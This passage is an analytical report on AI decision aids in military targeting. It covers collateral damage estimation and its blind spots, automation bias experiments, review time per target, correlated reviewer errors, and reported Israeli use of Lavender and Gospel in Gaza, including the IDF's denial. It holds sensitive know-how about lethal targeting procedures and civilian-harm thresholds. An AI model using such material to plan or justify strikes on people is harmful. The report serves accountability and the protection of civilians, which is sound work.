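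The same thing happens when software compares many ways of hitting one target. Suppose ten combinations of weapon, angle and aim point would each kill 6 people, and the estimates for them vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 2.9 on average. With 100 combinations, it will be about 1. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The more options a tool compares, the more likely it is that the chosen one looks best because of an error. The effect is weaker when the estimates share an error, such as a wrong figure for the number of residents, but that error makes all of them wrong.

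### How planners estimate civilian harm

The US method for estimating collateral damage is unusually well documented because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) was released. An analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target, then marks the area around it in which a weapon would pose more than a set level of risk. If that area contains no civilian buildings or people, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst moves to the next of the five levels, where stricter rules on the weapon usually shrink the area.

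At level 1, a single radius applies to almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory. Up to level 3, the accepted risk is less than a 10% chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. At level 4, it is less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings from the blast, and a guided bomb generally has to explode underground or inside the target building so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. Level 5 estimates casualties using tables of population density and casualty factors for different classes of weapon. Many strikes never reach level 5, and for those the commander sees the word "low" instead of a forecast of deaths.

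Parts of the method are deliberately cautious. The tables round distances up, for example, and analysts may assume that all the nearby buildings are as weak as the weakest. But the method leaves out several dangers:

- weapons that malfunction;
- civilians whose presence nobody could predict with reasonable certainty, such as passing drivers and pedestrians;
- secondary explosions, for instance when a bomb sets off stored ammunition.

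The Joint Chiefs of Staff also acknowledge that blast debris is a significant danger to civilians, but nobody had worked out its effects well enough to include them. If the latest image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. For a dynamic target, aircrew or ground controllers may make a quick estimate, typically by voice, which the instruction calls a degraded form of the method.

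According to a footnote in the instruction, feedback from operations indicates that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. If staff mistake a school for a barracks, even a careful estimate of the danger to people nearby will leave out the children inside.

Dillenburger found another possible source of underestimates. By his account, official practice treats everything within a weapon's radius as destroyed and everything beyond it as safe. In 100 simulated scenarios, this model put the collateral risk 51% lower than the average of three more gradual models, and the chance of destroying the target 37% higher. Both differences make a strike look more attractive. But he compared the models only with one another, not with real explosions. The official radii also rest on a low threshold of injury, which should make them larger than the ones he simulated, so the 51% may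 not apply to actual US estimates.

The Pentagon has since updated the instruction, most recently in July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still teaches the five levels. The course takes about 40 hours, and military schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use it too. Students get one hour on automated estimation, after their exams, and the school does not test them on it. An analyst can therefore qualify without showing that they can spot mistakes in the software's output.

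CICDE (2014), the French joint forces' doctrine, describes the estimation method as a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework. A commander may refuse a strike with a low estimate or seek approval for one with a high estimate. A force that wants a binding cap has to impose it separately.

### Harm beyond the blast

Radii and casualty tables measure what happens near the explosion, so they don't count someone who dies across town three weeks later because a water pump has stopped. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that the worst effects of attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from long disruption of connected services, not from the first strike. A power cut stops water pumps and hospital equipment, and damaged roads and markets cut people off from food.

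Suppose a night strike on an electricity substation would kill one person on average through blast. There is also a one-in-five chance that the power cut would outlast the fuel for a hospital's generators, which would kill 30 patients. That adds 6 expected deaths, for a total of 7. If the cap is 5 expected deaths, the strike passes only if the estimate leaves out the hospital deaths.

US practice accounts for some indirect harm. Analysts assess flooding, fire and toxic releases separately, and a decision can go to a higher authority because of these risks. But the practice has gaps even for physical damage to water supplies. For example, analysts need not account for irrigation ditches less than three metres wide.

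Optimisation makes gaps in the harm estimate more dangerous, because a tool that searches for strikes with low estimated harm will tend to find those whose harm the estimate leaves out. For example, if the estimate omits the patients in a hospital that depends on a substation, the substation will look safer to strike than a barracks on a busy street and will move up the list.

Better models could fill part of the gap. Energy companies and disaster planners already use software to forecast how one failure will lead to others. Geairon suggests that similar software could estimate how long a strike would cut off power, which districts would lose water and how hospitals would cope. A commander who had seen such a forecast would find it hard to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. But wartime data is patchy and often leaves out improvised repairs and informal aid routes. A forecast that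 omits them may still look complete. There is little public information about how armed forces use such models, or whether they do.

### Counting targets struck

Commanders also have measures of success, and these can influence a campaign more than any formula inside the software. US officials described the 2026 campaign against Iran largely by the number of targets struck. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon judged its commanders by that number, but if it did, they would have had an incentive to strike more targets, which could put more civilians at risk.

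Suppose ten analysts work a total of 120 hours in a day. If they spend two hours checking each target, they get through 60 and reject 6, which leaves 54 strikes. If they spend half an hour on each, they get through 240. Suppose this shorter check catches none of the bad targets, which are as common as before. The force then carries out 240 strikes, including 24 that the longer check would have stopped. Measured by targets struck, the day with shorter checks is more than four times as successful.

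A daily count also gives the same weight to a mortar, a headquarters and a wrongly identified house. Weapon–target assignment at least gives targets different values. A daily count also encourages staff to look for more candidate targets once the obvious ones have run out, which is how the average harm rose above the cap in the earlier example.

Commanders can choose another measure. Dillenburger quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who said on taking command in Afghanistan in 2009 that success would mean shielding Afghans from violence, not killing the enemy. This measure describes the campaign's purpose better, but protection is much harder to count each day than enemy deaths.

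### Do numbers displace judgement?

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage, as the law requires, takes judgement about the particular situation. She argues that armed forces have increasingly replaced this judgement with "quantification logics". Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths set in advance. If the estimate for a strike is below this number, an officer may be able to approve the strike without asking a superior.

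Formally, the cut-off only determines who must approve a strike. Dorsey fears that in practice commanders will use it to decide whether the strike is acceptable, so that one who sees a 4 where the limit is 5 stops thinking about who the four people are. She thinks decision aids make this more likely because they produce such numbers faster, for more targets, and present them as the result of an optimisation. She also points to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. An early estimate may keep influencing a commander's judgement even after new information has made it obsolete. Commanders who routinely accept the software's figures may also gradually lose the ability to make the assessment themselves. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) makes a similar case and traces the reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War, in which US commanders treated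 enemy body counts as a sign of progress.

Dorsey's argument is about how people are likely to behave, and she offers no measurements of commanders with and without such numbers. She accepts that the tools can also help to protect civilians. The arithmetic in the selection example gives her argument some support, because a commander who checks nothing beyond "below 5" cannot tell that the approved strikes kill 5.8 people on average.

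The opposing view is that a number at least makes the trade-off explicit. A commander who relies on judgement alone also decides how many civilian deaths a target is worth, but nobody else can see that figure or compare it with a colleague's. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that cut-off values force the military to discuss which civilian casualties are acceptable, and that nothing compels that discussion without something like them. The US military has since stopped using these values.

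People can also discover errors in explicit estimates. Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, told Defense Daily that compiling statistics on the estimates' accuracy is practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differ. Recalibration could correct the method if it systematically underestimates deaths. If it overestimates them, correcting it could let commanders attack some targets that they now needlessly avoid. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon calls its process rigorous and says it regularly updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. But the outlet also reports that pre-strike estimates have apparently not been checked against the casualties afterwards.

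Holewinski's and Lewis's arguments for using numbers depend on somebody comparing the estimates with the actual deaths. A force takes the risks Dorsey describes either way, but it benefits from the numbers only if it records its estimates, ideally publishes them, counts the dead and corrects its method. The count also needs sources other than the aerial video used for the estimate, because that video may not show bodies under a collapsed building.

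## Why does human approval miss the system's mistakes?

Outdated records, wrong labels and harm estimates that are too low all reach a person who could still stop the strike. The usual explanation for why that person approves it anyway is automation bias. Experiments only partly support this. In some, military participants resisted a machine's advice more than civilians did, or more than they resisted a human colleague's. Another explanation is how the organisation sets up the review, since it decides how many files the reviewer gets in a shift, what each one contains and which other sources the reviewer can consult.

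### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of automation bias in future officers. It compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey of nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser as either having undergone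 "extensive testing and training" or still being in training.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The researchers counted correct advice as rejected in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's.

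All four percentages are shares of every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right, so 3.9% understates how often participants followed wrong advice. A second analysis was limited to 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge and views of AI. In that analysis, cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are about twice the earlier ones because about half of the advice was wrong.

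The 44% for rejected advice is harder to interpret because it appears to include every round in which correct advice did not change the participant's answer, even if that answer was already right. Counted this way, cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or nearly 90%. But if they identified aircraft as accurately as they had in practice, when they got 77% right, correct advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they switched in about 29 of those, or half. By the same rough estimate, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in about 199 rounds, and they switched in 20, or 10%.

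On that reading, the cadets were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong, and algorithm aversion appeared far more common than automation bias mostly because of how the researchers counted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from the cadets' confidence in their first answers.

The gap between cadets and the public is also hard to explain. The public averaged 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice, but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task stayed the same and most people still know little about AI. The cadets were volunteers earning a small amount of course credit, and they differed from the public in selection, military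 training and exposure to AI, so the experiment can't show which of these helped them.

The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias. Participants always saw the aircraft and gave their own answer before hearing the AI's. The experiment therefore could not measure omission errors, in which a person overlooks something because the system did not flag it.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Such a label protects cadets who rely on it only if it is accurate, and a system's credentials can be very misleading, as with the US Air Force program that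 was 90% confident and 25% accurate.

### Some knowledge, and a good track record

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

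These rates cover both right and wrong advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. Still, the pattern is concerning when a force introduces a tool quickly. Maven's user numbers doubled in 2026, and many of the new users presumably know enough to use it but not to recognise where it fails.

People in the survey also relied more on advice when the task was harder, and less when they had done well during practice. They followed a human adviser more often than an AI when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in training.

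Better software can make reviewers more likely to miss its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 recommendations has understandably learned to see checking as a waste of time.

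A more accurate system can leave civilians no safer if its reviewers become less watchful. Suppose 10% of a system's nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Of every 1,000 nominations, 20 wrong ones get through. The developer then cuts the error rate to 4%, but reviewers grow less watchful and catch only half of the errors, so 20 still get through. The developer can truthfully announce that errors have fallen by more than half, although civilians are no safer. If reviewers had still caught 80% of the errors, only 8 would have got through.

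### Advice that people can't check

Participants deferred far more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), the first with 135 participants from a university and the second with 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images of possible target sites for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

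The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers had been right 72% and 65% of the time, but in the trials where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right 54% and 41% of the time. The robot's charming manner explains little of this, because people still reversed their answers 65% of the time when a plain machine only displayed its verdict as text. However, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

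People also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was as random as its disagreement. A staff officer could feel similarly reassured when a map, a summary and a database all label a building as a barracks, even if the map and the summary both took that label from the database.

The contrast with West Point probably has a lot to do with whether people could check their answers. The cadets' results come from rounds in which they could compare the aircraft with a guide, while participants in the robot experiments had only a fading memory of a flashed image. Those who reversed their answers had been less sure of them at the start (49% confident on average in the first experiment, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs). A commander who has only a one-page summary of a building is arguably in a similar position. But Holbrook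 and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel.

Human advisers can be just as influential as robot ones. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again.

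Almost half of the cadets changed a decision about civilian lives without learning any new fact about the war. The groups were small, and the changes weren't errors, because the dilemma had no correct answer. But they are a warning for anyone who designs the order in which a commander sees recommendations.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments on Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting aid. The 2,015 participants showed algorithm aversion, especially where the expected collateral damage was high, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers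 than from the decision aid. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

This evidence matters because much of the legal writing on decision aids simply assumes that officers will approve the output without checking it. Shereshevsky rightly criticises this assumption, but also warns against reading too much into a single study. The reported comparison concerns how willing people were to approve a strike, not whether they noticed when a recommendation was wrong. Someone could approve fewer targets when a machine recommends them than when a colleague does, and still be no better at identifying the wrong ones.

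The participants' extra caution also depended on seeing a high estimate of civilian harm. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the estimate may be too low to make an officer hesitate. Officers may therefore be least likely to distrust the system when its errors are most dangerous.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security also objects that soldiers may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. The reader contrasts the result with reports, since disputed, that Israeli officers approved some of Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. Another commenter, who had read the full paper, notes that participants with vengeful feelings towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, an experiment in a calm period could underestimate how many strikes soldiers would approve in a war that began with a massacre.

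American officers express similar caution. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust military AI with various features, on a scale from 0 to 1 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 when the system posed the highest risk to civilians. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for any strike system without a human to hold accountable.

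The survey measured attitudes, which a tired officer with a full queue may not act on. It also told respondents how precise each imaginary system was and how many civilians it would kill, two things officers in a war rarely know. The respondents' conditions for trust are sensible, but officers can apply them only if somebody gives them accurate information about the system.

The Australian Army Research Centre observed participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The results suggest that people working with a decision aid do not always consider the aid's data, contrary to what most researchers assume.

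Ignoring the software can also kill civilians. In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

General distrust of software is a poor rule for protecting civilians, because the harm from wrongly rejecting an output depends on what the output is. An officer who wrongly rejects "this is a target" usually misses a military opportunity, but wrongly rejecting "this is a civilian aircraft" can lead to hundreds of deaths.

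### What staff learn to trust and what they never see

Staff sometimes over-rely on a system because their superiors taught them to. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles twice struck friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to *Algorithms of war*, a Wavell Room article by Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, an investigation found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software".

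Experiments on individuals will not reveal failures caused by a unit's procedures. A cadet who sensibly doubts an AI on a questionnaire may later join a unit whose standing orders require a reason for every rejection but not for approvals. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures require personnel to trust algorithms more than their accuracy warrants, senior leaders cause the resulting mistakes, not operator bias.

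Organisations also decide which parts of the work people hand over to software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which the system handles technical and tactical detail, and people have more time for higher-level choices such as complying with the law of war. But whether an attack is lawful often depends on that detail. A lawyer can't judge whether an attack on a building is lawful without knowing who uses it, and the software may now handle that kind of detail.

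War on the Rocks (2026) describes a more extreme case as the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system has filtered out the alternatives and presents a single "best" target. The commander may study that target carefully and still never learn that an analyst had another explanation for, say, the vehicles outside the building. The article holds institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty responsible, because they have narrowed the choice before the commander sees it.

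No experiment described so far tests what happens when the system leaves something out, because the participants always had a case in front of them and only had to accept or reject the advice. This situation is close to the omission errors that the West Point study could not measure. Telling commanders to be more sceptical would help only a little, because they would also have to know what the system left out.

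Reviewers can miss a system's error when they share the assumption behind it, even if the evidence is on the screen. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people move. Its training data may contain few people who limp or use a mobility aid, so it may mark a disabled civilian as suspicious. A reviewer who also finds the person's gait odd will probably agree. Greipl thinks such errors are likely to go unnoticed when the output matches the reviewer's own view. Watching the same video for longer may only make the reviewer more certain, and Greipl doubts that requiring people to take more time would be enough.

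### Minutes per target

Reviewers do need some time, however, and the 2026 campaign against Iran suggests how little they might have. After the 1,000 targets of the first day, US forces kept up a pace of roughly 320 to 330 a day for more than five weeks. According to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration put the total at 11,000 by the 32nd day. Kahn and colleagues describe reports that Maven cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes.

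The armed forces have not published how many people reviewed these targets. Suppose there were 50, each working a 12-hour shift with no breaks or other duties. Together they would have 600 hours a day, or 36 person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and for a team of 20, the size of the Army targeting cell that matched the work that more than 2,000 people did in 2003. The highest rate, 5,000 a day, is the NGA official's estimate of what language models make possible.

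| Targets a day | Time per target with 50 reviewers | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 109 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |

If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander have to share 36 minutes of working time on each file, each has 12 minutes. That may be enough to read a summary, look at an image and compare the coordinates with the no-strike list, but it is not enough to request a new image, wait for it and ask a regional specialist what the building is now used for.

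The first day was probably less rushed than the table implies, because planners would have prepared many of those targets before the war. But a file that staff reviewed carefully months earlier may be out of date by the day of the strike. Early preparation also can't explain the pace of the following weeks unless planners had thousands more targets ready.

The boast by Palantir's Shyam Sankar works out at five minutes of planning per target, compared with about 110 to 220 hours for the 2003 Iraq war by the same reckoning. Much of the older work was presumably copying, formatting and searching that is not worth keeping. But some of it would have given a person a reason to open the underlying file, and it is unclear from Sankar's claim whether software now does that part of the work.

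In a hypothetical example, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target would get less than a hundredth of the attention it got before.

The shortage of time to review each target is avoidable, and is partly a choice about staffing. A force that wanted two hours of review for each of 1,000 targets a day would need 167 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. That is a lot of skilled people, but less than a tenth of the 2,000 in the 2003 cell. A force could use part of what it saves on finding targets to check them, or it could strike fewer.

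Stewart and Hinds argue in Wavell Room that supporters of decision aids oversimplify when they reply that faster searching leaves more time for the final decision. People come to understand a situation by working through it, they say, so a planner who is given a finished plan will have a weaker grasp of the people and circumstances involved. Extra time also gives commanders the chance to find another option, issue a warning or let civilians leave.

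Some checks can't be sped up. Somebody has to watch a target for as long as it takes to learn its "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes and when. Ten minutes of video on a school holiday won't show the children who arrive the next morning. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the head of US Central Command said that his forces did not have the "luxury of time" to develop the pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds add that older footage would not have helped much, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people in the city behaved.

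### Three signatures on one record

Armed forces use several checks in a row rather than relying on one hurried reviewer, and in theory this is very effective. Suppose three people check each target and each catches 90% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the first misses one error in 10, the second misses one in 10 of those, and the third misses one in 10 of what is left, so only one error in 1,000 gets past all three.

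Now suppose half of the errors are in a database entry that all three people trust. They will miss all of those errors, however carefully they work. They will catch nearly all the others, so about half of all errors will get through, roughly 500 times as many as before.

More generally, let c be the share of errors in a source that every reviewer trusts, d the share of other errors that each reviewer catches, and n the number of reviewers. Then:

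share of errors that pass = c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)ⁿ

With three reviewers who each catch 90% of the other errors, the results are:

| Share of errors in the trusted source | Share of all errors that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 50.05% |

Even a small weakness shared by all three reviewers can let through more errors than their separate mistakes do. If only 1% of errors sit in a source they all trust, and so go unnoticed, about eleven times as many errors get through as with fully independent checks. Making the reviewers better hardly helps. If half of all errors sit in the trusted source, about half would still get through even if each reviewer caught 99% of the other errors instead of 90%.

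In an ordinary staff, an analyst might confirm that a building is at the listed coordinates but rely on the database to identify it as a barracks. The specialist who estimates collateral damage uses the same identification to work out how many people are inside. The lawyer reads the analyst's summary and correctly concludes that a barracks is a lawful target. The commander then sees three honest approvals and may take them for three separate confirmations that the building is a barracks, although all three rely on the same database entry.

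Linking algorithms together can add to the problem. In Wavell Room, Stewart and Hinds describe how a small flaw in one algorithm's output can skew a second algorithm, which then feeds a third, until the mistake is almost impossible to trace. If five steps in a chain are each right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the final output is right only about 77% of the time. The reviewer sees only the final recommendation, with no sign of which step failed.

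Stewart and Hinds recommend checking a decision aid's output against multiple sources, and the formula shows why the choice of source matters more than the number of reviewers. If half of the errors are in the shared record, a fourth reviewer who reads the same record would still let about 50% of all errors through. If the fourth reviewer instead checked current street maps, local websites or recent video, and caught only 60% of the errors the others had missed, the share getting through would fall from 50% to 20%.

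## What is known about Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza?

A second source can protect civilians only if reviewers have to consult it. Israeli commanders reportedly dropped much of that requirement in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Most of the public evidence comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of what the soldiers said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, notes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the IDF gives outsiders access to its systems.

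### The three systems

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes places to attack. Israel's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, developed it, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The fullest description comes from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, which drew on some documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. By the Post's account, Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer then enters it in Israel's target database, the "target bank".

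Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine produced 100 in one day during the war of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that he was comparing nominations rather than strikes, but strikes increased too. The IDF used data science to hit 450 targets in that 11-day war, or about 41 a day. On 2 November 2023, it announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets since 7 October, or roughly 440 a day.

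+972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call revealed Lavender in April 2024, in an investigation for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) describes software that learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Its best-known inputs, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones, were first described in a book by Unit 8200's commander that never names Lavender. The Post's sources later confirmed that both can raise a person's score. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the army's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, though it could not see all of Lavender's inputs.

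"Where's Daddy?" tracks people whom officers have already marked and alerts the officers when one enters his family home. It can fail even if Lavender was right about the man. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) includes a soldier's recollection of a strike on an apartment after a father had gone out, leaving his phone and his two young daughters inside. In a case from Abraham's investigation, officers understood that a man was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. He and his family had moved elsewhere by then, but two other families with children were inside.

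### Four famous numbers

Four figures from the April 2024 investigation have circulated widely, often without the details that the officers gave with them.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked | Four of the six officers | People above Lavender's threshold at its peak; the number changed as the army moved the threshold |
| 10% marked wrongly | Several officers, citing an internal check | A random sample of several hundred names that staff checked by hand about two weeks into the war |
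| 20 seconds per target | One senior officer, "B.", about his own work | Confirming that the marked person was a man |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths | One officer for each number | The limit for a strike on a junior operative in the first weeks |

If 10% of 37,000 people were marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people. But the 10% figure came from a small sample. If staff checked 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

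More importantly, Abraham's account is unclear about what the checkers counted as correct. He writes that the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere he treats the 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry.

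The sample also can't cover the days when the army used a lower threshold, which generally reduces precision. B. said that when targets ran short, his unit attacked people with lower ratings because superiors were shouting for more targets. He said the software then sometimes began marking police officers and civil defence staff as targets.

None of these numbers shows how many people died. The army can't have attacked everyone on the list and killed the permitted number of civilians each time, because that would have meant 555,000 civilian deaths (37,000 marked people times 15), almost a quarter of Gaza's population. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that Gaza's health authorities count more than 73,000 people killed in the whole campaign.

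The 20 seconds B. described covered one step in approving a strike, though they are often misread as the time for the whole approval. Somebody still examined the expected collateral damage afterwards. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. Even 60 would have taken only 20 minutes, so a shortage of time does not fully explain why he checked so little. By his account, the procedure did not require him to check more.

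The check was also poorly suited to the system's errors. Officers assumed that a marked woman was a mistake because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from operatives who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and confirming that the person was male could not catch these.

### Relatives and neighbours

The 10% figure does not count people whom Lavender never marked but who died in the same building as a target. Officer "A." gave the example of one Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 such strikes and everyone in each house dies. If 10% of the targets are wrongly marked, the strikes kill 900 operatives and 10,100 civilians. If every target were identified correctly, the same number of strikes would kill 1,000 operatives and 10,000 civilians, which is only about 1%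 fewer civilian deaths.

Most of the deaths in this example result from the decision to bomb people at home and to accept ten civilian deaths for each person targeted. The officers said that in earlier wars the army reserved such attacks for senior commanders. After 7 October, it decided to use them against every member of Hamas's military wing.

The army could also change the limit on civilian deaths at any time. B. said it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks "really difficult" because his unit could not bomb a house while the whole family was home. Commanders then raised the limit again.

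Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against the junior operatives Lavender had marked, to save its expensive ones. An operative in a tower block might therefore escape attack, because hitting a single floor required a more expensive weapon. A bomb on a low building would bring it down on everyone inside. The IDF says that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided, and that aircraft systems calculate where to release the others. This could be true of the whole campaign even if the officers are right about the strikes on junior operatives.

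### Guessing who was at home

A limit on expected deaths depends on knowing who is in the building. Abraham's sources said that staff spent a lot of time checking this in earlier wars. In this war, software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had supposedly left, the software counted five people in a house with ten registered residents.

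Families who stay behind in a war are spread unevenly across houses. Suppose two neighbouring houses each had ten residents, and the ten people who remain all shelter in one of them. The software would estimate five deaths in each house, so both would pass a limit of five, although a strike on the occupied house would kill ten. One source said his unit bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

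A soldier told the Post that his unit had to use a similar tool for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The tool compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower with the number of people thought to live in the district. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less got a green light, and the case could go to a commander for a decision. At 25%, a block with 80 registered residents would still have 20 people in it. The soldier objected that the method ignored people whose phones were off or out of power, and children who had no phone.

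News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports testimony that the army destroyed neighbourhoods where it estimated that up to 25% of residents were still at home. This supports the soldier's account, but both witnesses were anonymous and could be the same person.

### The IDF's denial

The IDF rejects most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, which reported on Lavender at the same time as +972, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It later told the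 Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

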